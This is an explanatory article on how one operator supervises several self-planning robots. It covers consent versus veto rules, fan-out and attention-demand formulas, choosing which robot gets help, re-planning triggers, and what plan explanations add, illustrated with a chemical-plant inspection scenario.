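# Re-planning with robots while supervising several tasks, and what transparency adds

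## What it means to supervise robots that make their own plans

In supervised autonomy, robots plan and act by themselves while a person monitors them and can approve, change or stop what they do. Researchers usually study it under the name supervisory control, in which an operator exchanges instructions and reports with a computer from time to time, and the computer runs the machine in between. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) lists the operator's five jobs, usually done in a repeating cycle: planning the task, teaching the plan to the computer, monitoring for errors, intervening when the plan has run out or the computer needs help, and learning from the result.

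A plan is the set of actions, routes and times a robot is meant to follow to reach its goals. Re-planning means revising or replacing that plan during a mission because the situation, the goals or the available information has changed.

Supervised autonomy covers the range between remote driving, where a person steers the machine over a video link and it cannot move without them, and full autonomy, where nobody has a say once the machine has set off. *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People* (Haagensen, 2026) describes several uncrewed surveillance vessels working at once under one control centre on shore, where operators monitor them and step in when required. Robotaxis are closer to full autonomy. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or some 43 vehicles per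 agent. The agents do not watch the vehicles continuously. They answer requests from the driving software, which can use or reject their answers. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven American operators of self-driving vehicles how often their remote agents step in, and all of them refused to say.

### A blocked corridor

An operator sits in the control room of a chemical plant and supervises four wheeled inspection robots. Each robot drives a round of pumps and valves, photographs the gauges and plans its own route. The operator also keeps the radio log, typing in the time and content of every call from the maintenance crews. The log is a side task, meaning work the operator must do besides supervising the robots. (Experimenters also use side tasks to measure how much attention a person has to spare.)

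At ten o'clock, Robot 3 is on its way to Pump 12 when it finds scaffolding across the east corridor. Its planner finds a route through the loading bay that takes four minutes longer. The robot then sends the operator a re-plan prompt, which is a request to review the new plan. The planner's map doesn't show that a crew is due to start hosing down the loading bay at five past ten. The operator has that information in the log because the crew radioed it in earlier.

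What Robot 3 does while the prompt is on the screen depends on how the designers have divided authority between planner and operator.

### Consent and veto

The usual way to describe how work is divided between a person and a machine is a ten-level scale, which *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed for remotely operated underwater vehicles. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) later combined such a scale with four stages of work that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A robot can therefore be highly automated in finding a route but much less automated in starting to follow it.

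| Level | Division of authority | Robot 3 at the scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator does everything | The operator works out a new route by hand |
| 2–4 | The planner offers all the options, a few, or one | The operator picks a route and sends it |
| 5 | The planner carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | Robot 3 stands still until the operator agrees |
| 6 | The planner acts unless the operator objects within a set time | Robot 3 leaves for the loading bay after, say, 30 seconds |
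| 7–9 | The planner acts and reports afterwards: as a rule, on request, or at its own discretion | Robot 3 changes route, and the operator may learn of it later |
| 10 | The planner acts alone and ignores the operator | Robot 3 changes route, and the operator has no say |

Levels 5 and 6 matter most for re-planning. Human-factors researchers call them management by consent and management by exception, though "veto" is a plainer word for the latter. Under consent, the robot waits until the operator approves its plan, while under veto it goes ahead unless the operator objects. Consent therefore tends to cause delays, and veto tends to let bad plans through. If the operator is busy with the radio log, for example, Robot 3 stays at the scaffolding under consent, but under veto it enters the loading bay just as the hosing starts.

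Pilots seem to see the trade-off similarly. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) reviews a survey by Olson and Sarter in which most airline pilots preferred consent under normal circumstances because it gave them more control. They preferred veto when they were short of time, had a heavy workload, or faced a task that was very complex or not very critical. But requiring consent does not guarantee an effective check. In a later simulation by Olson and Sarter, pilots under time pressure often had difficulty detecting conflicts before consenting, especially when the automation did more than they expected.

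Experiments with simulated drones have given mixed results on which rule is better. In a 2002 study that Chen and colleagues summarise, Ruff and colleagues gave each participant one, two or four drones. Consent produced the most targets destroyed per missile fired and the best awareness of the situation, while veto produced the worst awareness. But when the automation was right 95% of the time instead of always, participants under consent double-checked its proposals and had a higher workload than under veto. In a 2004 follow-up with two or four drones, the performance advantage of consent disappeared.

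Mitchell and colleagues also report that participants in the follow-up's veto condition rarely let the automation act. When notified of what it was about to do, they consistently did the same thing by hand. This did not change the plan, and it used up attention that the veto was supposed to save. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that participants either did not trust the recommendations or did not evaluate them properly.

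In their own experiment, Mitchell and colleagues had one person manage four simulated drones on a strike mission, with four levels of automated help and either few or many re-plans. The veto level scored best on several measures, but drones also destroyed friendly targets more often under it. Operators did worst at a level where the software suggested a remedy and left the decision to them. That level also displayed predictions of when the operator would be overloaded. Mitchell and colleagues blame the display, because people tried to perfect all four drones' schedules at once and were overwhelmed, so the result is weak evidence against consent itself. The choice between the rules seems to depend on whether an idle robot or one carrying out a bad plan is worse for a given job.

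Idle time can cause problems outside the laboratory too. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a person to confirm the choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. A spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then updated the software to give the cars information about the outage, so they can proceed more decisively.

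### From the obstacle to the next log entry

Suppose the plant uses the consent rule. Robot 3's sensors detect the scaffolding. Errors can start here, because a sensor may mistake a hanging plastic sheet for a wall. The planner then searches its map for another route. Even a flawless search can produce a bad route, because the map does not include the crew with the hoses.

The prompt appears while the operator is typing up a radio call, and 40 seconds pass before the operator looks at it. Such lapses are common. In a study by Muthard and Wickens that Chen and colleagues cite, pilots detected only about 30% of the changes that should have led them to revise their flight plans. In another study from the same review, participants watched video from an aerial and a ground robot and had to report whenever a target icon jumped to a new place on the map. They missed these jumps most often when the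 ground robot stopped and its status bar flashed at the same moment. A flashing prompt from Robot 3 could similarly cause the operator to miss a change at Robot 2.

When the operator looks up, an earlier question from Robot 1 is also waiting, so Robot 3 waits another 20 seconds. The operator then needs 30 seconds to understand Robot 3's proposal and answer it. Switching tasks takes up part of that time. Squire and colleagues found that it slowed operators' responses by several seconds, particularly when automation was involved.

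A robot may stand still for 90 seconds even though its operator spends only 30 of them on its problem. Mitchell and colleagues divide lost time into the time a robot waits while the operator works on its problem, the time it waits for the operator to finish with another vehicle, and the time it waits because the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. In their experiment, most of the lost time passed before the operator noticed the problem. These waits limit fan-out, the number of robots one operator can handle at once.

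Workload is the mental demand on the operator. Operators usually rate their own on a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next, and an operator can manage the first two but fail at the third. For Robot 3, it means seeing the prompt, understanding that the scaffolding blocks the direct route to Pump 12, and predicting that the robot will reach the loading bay at about the same time as the water.

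The operator now accepts the new route, edits it (for instance, by adding a wait until the hosing is over) or overrides it with a different instruction. The operator can also make mistakes. Self-driving companies have assured Congress that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but Senator Markey's office (2026) points to a federal accident investigation involving a Waymo car that casts doubt on this.

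Then the operator goes back to the log and tries to remember what the last caller said. The interruption harms both tasks. Cummings found that chat messages drew people away from supervising simulated missiles and left them less aware of the situation when they returned.

### Right advice, wrong advice

A robot's proposed plan is advice, and the operator cannot be sure whether it is good. A plan counts as right if the operator had no better one available at the time. The plan can be right or wrong, and the operator can accept or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes.

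| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is right | Correct acceptance | Disuse |
| The plan is wrong | Misuse | Correct rejection |

Misuse occurs if the operator lets Robot 3 go through to the loading bay and it drives into the hoses. Disuse occurs if the operator still sends the robot on a longer way round after the crew has cancelled the job. The terms come from a 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley, who used them more broadly, for any over-reliance on automation and any neglect of it. The hit rate is the share of correct advice that the operator accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects.

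Supervising these robots depends heavily on trust, which Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This attitude does not always go with reliance, which is a behaviour. For example, an operator may trust the planner but have no time to use it. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the automation's abilities (overtrust) can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of them (distrust) can lead to disuse.

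In principle, according to Chen and colleagues, an operator should intervene only if their own decision is more likely to be correct than the machine's. In practice, people judge both probabilities badly, and they rely on the machine sometimes too much and sometimes too little. In one experiment, about half the participants followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. In another, participants knew that a target-detection aid was better than they were, yet 84% of them tended to underuse it. Dzindolet and colleagues found that people who made up their minds before seeing the machine's answer tended to stick to their own, while people who saw the answer together with the picture tended to over-rely on it.

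### Two questions about explanations

Transparency is the degree to which an operator can see a robot's or planner's goals, reasons and expected outcome. Other fields use the word differently. Alonso and de la Puente (2018), in *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, note that an exoskeleton counts as transparent when the wearer feels no resistance from it. One way to provide transparency is an explanation, which is a statement or display that gives the reasons for a plan or action. A line on the map showing Robot 3's new route provides some transparency, but it becomes an explanation only if the display also gives the reason for the route, such as "east corridor blocked, loading bay is the shortest open route".

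Earlier research suggests that such notes would help. Roth and colleagues, as described by Mitchell and colleagues, found that people could follow the plans an automated controller made for a group of drones but could not see the reasons behind them, so they could neither judge the plans nor predict the effects of changing them. An operator who reads that the plan relies on the loading bay being open can check the radio log and catch the mistake if the bay is closed. If the stated reason is sound, the operator may not need to check the route by camera.

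These hopes raise two separate empirical questions. Do explanations improve the joint decision, meaning the plan that the operator and planner finally arrive at? And do they reduce unnecessary interventions, in which an operator intervenes on a robot that would have done as well or better if left alone?

The answers can differ. An operator who accepts everything never intervenes needlessly, and also never stops a bad plan. Some simple arithmetic shows how far apart the two can get. Let p be the share of plans that are right, H the hit rate and C the correct rejection rate. Assume that every rejection of a right plan is an unnecessary intervention, and that every rejection of a wrong plan leads to a better one. Then:

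- share of good joint decisions = pH + (1 − p)C
- share of prompts that end in an unnecessary intervention = p(1 − H)

C does not appear in the second line. Suppose the planner sends 100 prompts and 80 of its plans are right. Without explanations, the operator accepts 72 of the 80 right plans and rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones, making 87 good decisions and 8 unnecessary interventions. When the planner adds a fluent explanation to every prompt, the operator agrees more readily, accepting 78 of the right plans but rejecting only 5 of the wrong ones. Unnecessary interventions fall from 8 to 2, but good decisions also fall, from 87 to 83.

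## How one operator's attention is divided among several robots

To judge Robot 3's route, the operator at the plant has to take time away from three other robots and the radio log. How often the operator can do this depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can be left alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long the operator spends on a robot before leaving it again. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) treats both as averages and points out that neglect time depends on the standard the designer sets. A robot that only has to keep moving can be left alone for longer than one that also has to keep to a timetable.

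### Attention demand and fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, combine the two quantities into robot attention demand, which is the share of an operator's time that one robot takes up. Fan-out is its inverse:

- robot attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)
- fan-out = 1 / robot attention demand = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

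Suppose each inspection robot runs for 210 seconds on average before it needs help, and the operator needs 30 seconds to help it. The attention demand is 30/240, or 0.125, and the fan-out is 8. After leaving one robot, the operator has time to help seven others before the first one needs help again. The four robots at the plant take up half the operator's time.

If the radio log takes 30% of the operator's time, 70% remains for robots. Each robot takes 12.5%, so the operator can handle five (0.7/0.125 = 5.6).

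This arithmetic assumes identical robots. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with the others. Suppose Robot 4 is an older model that needs help after 80 seconds. The other three need 30 seconds each, 90 in all, so Robot 4 may have to wait even though the whole team needs only about 65% of the operator's time.

Researchers can measure a robot's attention demand by giving its operator a side task with countable results. The fraction of time the robot leaves free for that task is 1 minus its attention demand. Olsen and Goodrich suggest asking the operator to count bullfinches in the trees along the robot's route. An interface demands less attention if it lets people find more birds without slowing the robot. In an experiment they describe, people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot, and they solved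 many more problems when the robot did more of the driving itself.

A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. A robot that drives at half speed takes longer to reach its next obstacle, so the operator can ignore it for longer, but it also gets less done. Olsen and Goodrich also imagine a robot that takes instructions in formal logic. It might run alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so much effort that its attention demand would go up.

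Interaction time also changes with the number of robots. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts: checking all the robots and picking one, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and entering the command. The first two should take longer as the team grows. If having eight robots raised the interaction time from 30 seconds to 45, the estimated number of robots one operator can handle would drop from 8 to 5.7, so an operator given eight robots based on the first estimate would have too many.

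### Robots that wait

The formula also assumes that the operator turns to each robot the moment it needs help. Robot 3 stood at the scaffolding for 90 seconds, and the operator worked on its route for only the last 30. Mitchell and colleagues' breakdown of lost time suggests a correction, which is to count the whole stop instead of only the last part:

- fan-out with waiting = 1 + neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time)

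Adding the 40 seconds before the operator noticed gives 1 + 210/70, so the estimate falls from 8 to 4. Adding the 20 seconds in the queue as well gives 1 + 210/90, or 3.3, which is fewer robots than the plant has. This last figure is somewhat too low, because the operator spent those 20 seconds helping another robot and the formula counts them twice. The waits still reduce production, since each robot works for 210 seconds out of every 300, or 70% of the time, compared with 87.5% if help always came at once.

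False alarms further reduce the number of robots one operator can handle. In *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) object that the standard measure ignores false alarms and assumes ideal switching between robots. If each robot sent one needless prompt per cycle and the operator took 15 seconds to dismiss it, the original estimate of 8 robots would fall to 5.3. This is one reason to limit how often a planner prompts for a new plan.

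Actual performance also levels off and then declines as robots are added. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (2011), Crandall, Cummings and colleagues had 16 people each direct two, four, six and eight simulated robots in a search of an unfamiliar building. The operators had eight minutes to collect up to 22 tokens and get every robot out, and they lost a point for each robot left inside. They scored best with four to six robots. With eight, they tended to send in more than they could manage and then spent the last minute rushing them out. They could have left two of the eight idle and scored as well as with six, but only three people did.

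### How long the operator thinks a robot can manage

Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time as if it depended only on the robot. They put a simulated robot at a random place, gave it a random goal and timed how long it made progress without help. The results were consistently too high to fit what people did with the robots. Videotapes showed that people redirected robots heading for dead ends before they got stuck. People also often did not trust the robots to solve small problems, so they gave the robots short, easy goals and came back sooner. A third difficulty was that robots sometimes kept moving while people were instructing them. Olsen and Wood switched to measuring the time from one command until the robot stopped making progress or received another command.

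*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) adds the operator's judgement to the model. It splits neglect time into how long the robot can operate by itself and how long the operator estimates that it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit, called potential fan-out. Actual fan-out falls further below this limit the further the operator's estimate is from the robot's ability. In the paper's study, the two most common older models both predicted that people could handle more robots than they did, and the new model's predictions were closer.

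As a rough example, suppose an inspection robot can run alone for 210 seconds, but the operator expects trouble after 60 and always checks by then. If each check takes 30 seconds, the operator can handle 1 + 60/30 = 3 robots, while a formula that uses only the robot's actual ability predicts 1 + 210/30 = 8. If the operator instead overestimates how long the robot can run alone and returns after 400 seconds, the robot will have stood still for 190 of them.

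*Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) later confirmed the new model's better accuracy in a second test setting. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, reports three experiments and concludes that the number of robots a person can handle depends on how well the person's attention matches what the robots can do, and that more autonomy alone does not raise it. Perkins also found that commanding whole groups of robots allowed larger teams but made operators less able to see and direct each robot.

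Transparency could help close this gap between what a robot can do and what the operator thinks it can do. If Robot 3's display showed that its route was clear for the next three minutes, the operator would have reason to leave it alone for longer than 60 seconds. An operator who saw that the route depended on an unconfirmed door would have reason to check sooner. Only experiments can show whether explanations make people more willing to leave a robot alone, but the minimum benefit needed can be calculated. If reading the display adds 10 seconds to each 30-second interaction, the operator has to stay away for more than 80 seconds, instead of 60, before the display increases the number of robots the operator can supervise.

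An operator may also be right to return to a robot early. In Olsen and Wood's experiments, some people stepped in because they had seen a dead end that the robot could not detect, and others because they doubted a robot that would have managed. Only the second kind of intervention was unnecessary, and a useful display would reduce it without discouraging the first.

### A search robot with and without a planner

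*Plan or not* (2014) tested how much attention a robot's own planner saves. A humanoid robot searched a simulated office building after a disaster such as a fire, while each participant watched remotely through its camera. The building had 16 rooms in four groups, and the team had 20 minutes to report the number of casualties in as many rooms as possible.

The 19 volunteers, mostly in their mid-twenties, were students or others from the same campus, and each worked with only one version of the robot. In both versions, the screen listed the actions the robot could take next. After each action, the computer beeped and gave the participant 10 seconds to choose another. The robot with a planner highlighted its next step and took it if the participant did nothing, which gave the participant a form of veto. The robot without a planner waited until the participant chose.

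Some of the doors between rooms were blocked. One minute into the task, the experimenters told the participant which ones, but the robot could detect a blocked door only by trying and failing to push it open. The operator at the plant likewise has information that Robot 3's planner lacks. Participants also had a side task, a set of three-dimensional visualisation puzzles. To discourage guessing, the experimenters deducted half a question's score for each wrong answer.

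Teams with the planning robot reported more rooms than teams whose robot had no planner. The experimenters also ran the planning robot three times without human help, and the teams without a planner did no better than it did alone, even though their human members had been told about the doors. Differences among the three arrangements were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The two groups of participants also differed significantly in time spent on the puzzles (p < 0.001) and in puzzle accuracy (p < 0.01). *Plan or not* describes the teams with the planning robot as the better performers overall.

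The share of time that participants gave the robot also differed (p < 0.01). *Plan or not* converts this share into a fan-out of 2.30 with the planner and 1.66 without it, which round down to two robots and one. By the formula above, the robot took up about 43% of a person's attention with the planner and about 60% without it.

The number of 10-second windows that participants let pass rose during the mission, as they found that the robot could choose sensible steps by itself, and fell again near the end. *Plan or not* suggests that people at first preferred to rely on themselves, and stepped in more as time ran out to try to improve the result. The rise fits the model of Perkins and colleagues, because the robot's ability stayed the same while the participants' estimate of it rose to match it.

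On the questionnaires, participants rated the planning robot as more likeable and more trustworthy. Their workload ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.98), although the planning robot had taken up less of their time. *Plan or not* also reports no significant difference in situation awareness (p = 0.67), but the test statistic printed beside that p-value corresponds to about 0.08, so with so few participants a real difference remains possible. The paper suggests that the highlighted next step may have helped people follow what the robot was doing.

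Two features of the design limit what the fan-out figures can show. Nobody in the study supervised more than one robot, so the figure of 2.30 is calculated from one person's use of time and leaves out the time lost in switching between robots. The two versions also differed in whether the robot kept going or stopped when the participant was busy, so some of the benefit may come from the veto rule rather than from planning. *Plan or not* acknowledges that a more accurate comparison would have to separate the effects of planning and the veto rule.

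### Software that chooses which robot gets help

When several robots need help at once, the operator has to pick one, and picking takes time too. Software can make or suggest the choice.

One approach treats the operator's task as a restless bandit, a mathematical problem of dividing limited attention among several processes that keep changing even when unattended. Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, apply it to robots driving through a city, for example to deliver packages. At each point on its route, a robot may move on or get stuck, and the chances of each change when an operator takes over. A stuck robot cannot move on until someone helps it.

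Finding the best decision for the whole fleet quickly becomes impractical, because the number of possible combinations of the robots' situations grows exponentially with the number of robots. Dahiya and colleagues instead calculate a score for each robot separately, called the Whittle index. Suppose that helping a robot carries a fixed penalty. As the penalty rises, fewer robots are worth helping. A robot's index is the penalty at which helping it and leaving it alone are equally good. Operators then help the robots with the highest indices.

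A robot can have a high index before it gets stuck, for instance when it is about to enter a difficult street. In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, this policy's cost was at most 1.13 times that of the best possible policy. In larger simulations, it did better than several simpler rules. The worst of these was to help only robots that were already stuck, choosing at random when there were more of them than operators.

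The method requires that a robot better left alone at one penalty for using an operator is also better left alone at any higher penalty. Between 940 and 999 of 1,000 randomly generated problems met this condition, depending on how much weight the calculation gave to later outcomes. A bigger obstacle in practice is that the software needs the right probabilities, including how much an operator improves them. Dahiya and colleagues also assume that robots run into trouble independently of one another and that all operators are equally good.

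Scheduling methods plan the operator's time in advance. According to Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Cai and colleagues (2022) used an optimisation with known task lengths to schedule help for robots that can finish their tasks alone but finish faster with assistance. In the simplest case, where every robot can only wait and every question takes equally long, the operator should start with the robot whose delay does the most harm. A fixed timetable suits re-planning poorly, however, because the need to re-plan can arise from something unexpected, such as scaffolding.

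A third approach learns the operator's own priorities. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, first observe which robot a person chooses to control in a small fleet, where the person can still keep an eye on all of them. The software then fits a score φ to each robot's situation, using the rule

- probability of choosing robot i = e^φ(i) / (sum of e^φ(j) over all robots j)

so that a robot scoring one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. In a large fleet, the software applies the same scores and switches the person to the robot with the highest one.

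The rule compares robots with one another, which matters because an operator may pass over a robot in trouble to help one in worse trouble. In a test with a simulated operator, Swamy and colleagues trained the software on four robots and applied it to twelve. It agreed with the operator's true preference 79% of the time, compared with 32% for a simpler method that treated every robot the operator passed over as not needing help. They then had twelve people manage twelve simulated robots, and the participants did significantly better when the software chose robots for them than when they chose on their own. But the software copies whatever priorities it observes, so an operator who always neglects Robot 4 in a small fleet will teach it to neglect similar robots in a large one.

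### Looking for the answer before asking

All these methods assume that a robot needs help, but in Wang and colleagues' model, from October 2026, an agent may find the answer itself. The model covers AI agents that do office work for one person, each missing one piece of information. In each period, an agent can search existing records, continue work that does not depend on the answer, or send the person a question. After asking, it can keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. Similarly, if Robot 3's planner had access to the plant's maintenance schedule, it could check for jobs in the loading bay before prompting the operator.

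Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the records, and a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure, the next search has about a 21% chance, and after two, about 14%, so at some point asking becomes better than searching again.

An agent that still has other work can ask the operator sooner, because it can work while it waits for an answer. An agent with nothing else to do would lose that time, so it may as well search first. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the probability that the person had to answer under the best policy rose from 0.50 to 0.75 when one unit of other work was added. A low number of questions is therefore poor evidence that a system uses the operator's attention well.

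In the model, the best order of answers also depends on the whole set of waiting questions. Wang and colleagues compare three tasks. Task A is the most urgent, and a search has a 75% chance of solving it. Task B is less urgent, and a search has only a 10% chance of solving it. Task C is the least urgent, and only the person can solve it. If just A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first. If C is waiting too, the person should start with B and let A's agent search, because the search will probably succeed and leave the person free for C. No score calculated for each task separately can produce both orders. This does not contradict Dahiya and colleagues' results, since their stuck robots cannot free themselves and their index only approximates the best policy.

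Wang and colleagues therefore estimate how much the tasks in each pair delay each other by sharing the person, and add up these delays. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the resulting policy cost on average 0.07% more than the optimum, and 18% to 31% less than three simple rules for when to ask.

In a smaller trial, AI agents chose suppliers for a purchase while a script simulated the person. When searches were expensive and the person was available a quarter of the time, accounting for shared attention saved 11.2% on average, though the saving varied widely from case to case. When searches were expensive but the person was always available, it saved nothing. The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct, which is optimistic for a plant where a maintenance schedule can be out of date.

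### Suggesting a robot or imposing one

Crandall and colleagues used data from the 16-person study to calculate which robots an operator should help first in each minute of the mission. Their model predicted that people with eight robots would score almost three points more if they followed this order. But calculated priorities can be wrong, and the researchers argue from their second experiment that the priorities should guide operators without dictating to them.

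Twelve new participants each managed eight robots in three modes. In the manual mode, they chose robots themselves. In the guided mode, the screen highlighted recommended robots, but participants could pick any. In the automatic mode, they pressed a "Next" button and the software picked the robot. Average scores did not differ significantly across the modes (p = 0.61), and the automatic mode did not bring the predicted gain.

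Part of the reason was that people took about 1.6 seconds longer over each interaction in the automatic mode than in the manual mode, while the model used the same interaction time for both. In the automatic mode they had not chosen the robot, so they sometimes had to work out what was going on before they could help. An upgrade to the test computer also made the original predictions inaccurate, because it made the mouse wheel more sensitive and cut the time for a visual search from 20 seconds to 15. Since such a small equipment change can have this effect in a laboratory, a model of a working plant will need frequent correction.

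Eight of the twelve participants liked the guided mode best, and eight liked the automatic mode least. Several said the suggestions drew their attention to robots they might otherwise have missed. Participants still often followed their own judgement. Their choices matched the recommendations about 60% of the time in the guided mode, compared with about 50% in the manual mode, where they saw no recommendations.

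These preferences and the errors in the model support guidance more strongly than the scores do. However, participants reported a lower workload with the automatic mode, and in Swamy and colleagues' study, software that switched people between robots without asking improved results. The two experiments differ in many ways, but one possible reason for their different results is that Swamy and colleagues' software had learned its priorities from operators' choices, while Crandall and colleagues' software imposed an order that most participants did not consider ideal. A highlighted suggestion seems safer than automatic switching for a plant where conditions change and the operator hears things over the radio that the software has no record of.

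### Ratios in robotaxi fleets

Companies with commercial fleets report many more robots per operator than these experiments used. Waymo has about 43 vehicles per remote agent, so the average vehicle can take up at most about 84 seconds of an agent's time per hour, or 2.3%, though vehicles in service could take up more if others were parked. By comparison, the robot with a planner in *Plan or not* took up about 43% of its operator's time.

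The two figures come from different jobs. Participants in the experiment followed one robot through its camera and could redirect it after every action, while Waymo's agents only answer requests. The ratio also does not show whether requests are rare or just quick to answer. Intervention rates would show which, but the companies would not disclose them to Senator Markey's office.

Remote agents also work as a pool, so a vehicle does not have to wait for one particular person. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, found signs in an experiment that several operators who coordinate may have spare capacity that does not show up when each works alone. A pool helps most when requests come at different times, but in the San Francisco power cut they came together. If 43 cars sent a request to one agent at the same moment and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car would wait 21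 minutes before the agent began to answer it.

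## What starts a re-plan, and how often the operator should be asked

An operator's queue gets longer the more often the robots need attention, and a planner can produce new plans much faster than a person can review them. *When does a human replan?* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2018) describes a path planner that finds a new route in less than two seconds. The designer therefore has to choose the triggers, which are the events that lead to a re-plan prompt.

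### Reasons to interrupt

The clearest trigger is a change in the environment that makes the current plan impossible, such as the scaffolding in front of Robot 3. Sometimes a robot can tell only that something has gone wrong. Shaikh and Goodrich, in *Intent-based Robotic Path-Replanning*, mention a rover called Hyperion, which re-planned if it did not reach a waypoint by the scheduled time.

It is harder to decide when to interrupt an operator about a robot whose plan still works. Shaikh and Goodrich propose three triggers for the software and one for the operator:

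- Time: the robot prompts the operator at a fixed interval, whether or not anything has changed.
- Drift: the robot prompts the operator when its path no longer matches the balance of objectives that the operator chose.
- A different kind of path: the robot prompts the operator when the new path goes round an obstacle on the other side.
- The operator's own request: the operator pauses the robot and puts it on a new path.

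Two paths belong to the same homotopy class if you can bend one into the other without crossing an obstacle. Two routes along opposite walls of the east corridor are in the same class, but the route through the loading bay is in another because a block of the building lies between it and the corridor. Even if the corridor and loading bay routes are equally fast and safe on the planner's map, the operator may know something about the loading bay that matters.

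At each trigger, the screen shows the current path as a dashed line and the new one as a solid line, with one button to keep the current path and another to switch. The new path is not always an improvement, since both paths may suit the operator, or neither may. To avoid irritating people, Shaikh and Goodrich allow at most one prompt triggered by drift or a different path between one timed prompt and the next.

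### When a path has drifted too far

An operator who sends a robot somewhere usually also cares how it gets there. In Shaikh and Goodrich's military scenario, the operator balances travelling quickly, staying out of the enemy's sight and saving fuel. Each objective has a colour, and the operator mixes the colours on the screen to choose a trade-off. For instance, mixing red for speed with green for stealth produces a brown path that is fairly quick and fairly well hidden.

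The software turns this mixture into a list of weights, h, that add up to 1. It also gives each path a score between 0 and 1 on each objective, by comparing it with the other candidate paths:

- score = (highest cost − this path's cost) / (highest cost − lowest cost)

These scores form a second list, O. The software then measures how well the path matches the operator's wishes by the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows from the same point:

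- similarity = (h · O) / (|h| |O|)

A similarity of 1 means the arrows point in exactly the same direction. The robot starts on the path with the highest similarity. If circumstances change on the way, the software recalculates the scores, using the old costs for the stretch already travelled and the new costs for the rest. The path has drifted too far when its similarity falls below a threshold. Shaikh and Goodrich do not give a value for this threshold.

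Suppose the operator at the plant gives speed a weight of 0.3 and keeping clear of work crews a weight of 0.7. Robot 3's path scores 0.4 for speed and 0.9 for clearance, so its similarity to the operator's weights is almost exactly 1. Then a crew moves close to the path and the clearance score drops to 0.3. The similarity falls to 0.87, which is below the threshold of 0.95, so the operator gets a prompt.

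A weakness of this rule is that the cosine depends only on the relative sizes of the scores. If both of Robot 3's original scores were halved, the path would be much worse but the similarity would not change. If the speed score instead rose from 0.4 to 0.9 and clearance stayed the same, the similarity would fall to 0.93 and trigger a prompt about a path that had only improved. A designer using this trigger would probably also want to check the absolute size of the scores.

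Shaikh and Goodrich also asked 50 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to judge the three automatic triggers. Participants looked at three still images for each trigger. They rated how satisfied they were that the robot had asked for advice, and how likely they were to recommend the new path, on scales from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Timed prompts averaged 2.87, which is close to neutral. Different-path prompts averaged 1.81 and drift prompts 2.01. (The paper gives 1.82 for drift, but the six ratings it lists average 2.01.)

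Timed prompts did significantly worse than the other two kinds. But one of the three timed images scored about as well as the drift images, so participants may have been judging whether the new path looked useful, regardless of what triggered the prompt. They also had no other work to do, so the survey could not measure how much an interruption disrupts other tasks.

### The OPS-USERS simulation

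Researchers at MIT studied that drawback with a simulated mission called OPS-USERS (Onboard Planning System for Unmanned Vehicles Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance). As Cummings, How and colleagues describe it in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, one operator supervises a fixed-wing drone, a rotary-wing drone, an uncrewed boat and an armed drone. Together, the vehicles search an area for moving targets, track those they find and destroy the hostile ones.

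The planner is decentralized, so the vehicles divide the tasks among themselves. Each vehicle bids for a task according to how much the task would improve its own plan, and the highest bidder gets it. The vehicles repeat this until no two have the same task. With four vehicles and ten tasks, the process takes less than a second. The vehicles can also swap tasks without asking the operator.

The operator decides which tasks belong in the plan. The operator also creates search tasks in neglected areas, identifies each target as hostile, friendly or unknown, sets its priority, approves every weapon launch and answers chat messages. When the planner has a better schedule, a button turns green and flashes. Pressing it opens a screen that compares the area searched and the number of tasks included under the current and proposed schedules. The operator can accept the proposal, ask for changes or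 keep the current schedule.

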